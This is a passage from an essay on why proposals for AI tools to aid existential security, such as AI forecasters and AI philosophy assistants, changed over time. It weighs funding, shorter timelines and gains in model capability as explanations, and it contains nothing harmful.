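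New funders explain less of the change in the proposals than gains in language models do. The Future Fund collapsed before the field had a name, and FLF's fellowship began four months after *AI Tools for Existential Security* was published. FLF's money may have encouraged people to build prototypes, but it came too late to have prompted the main ideas.

Shorter AI timelines are a stronger rival explanation, though they are hard to separate from gains in capability because better models are one reason people expect transformative AI sooner. They explain the urgency well. A forecaster that beats professionals is useful whenever it arrives, but only someone who expects crucial decisions within a few years needs it immediately. Shorter timelines don't explain why the main obstacle changed. If models had stayed as weak as they were in 2021, people who expected transformative AI soon would still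 have had to worry about whether AI could forecast at all.

The different treatment of forecasting and philosophy also suggests that gains in capability shaped the proposals. Timelines shortened for both, but only forecasting has a clear record of improvement. Forethought now expects forecasting accuracy to keep improving and a good track record to win people's trust. For philosophy, it still cites the problem Dai described in 2019, that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is doing philosophy well.
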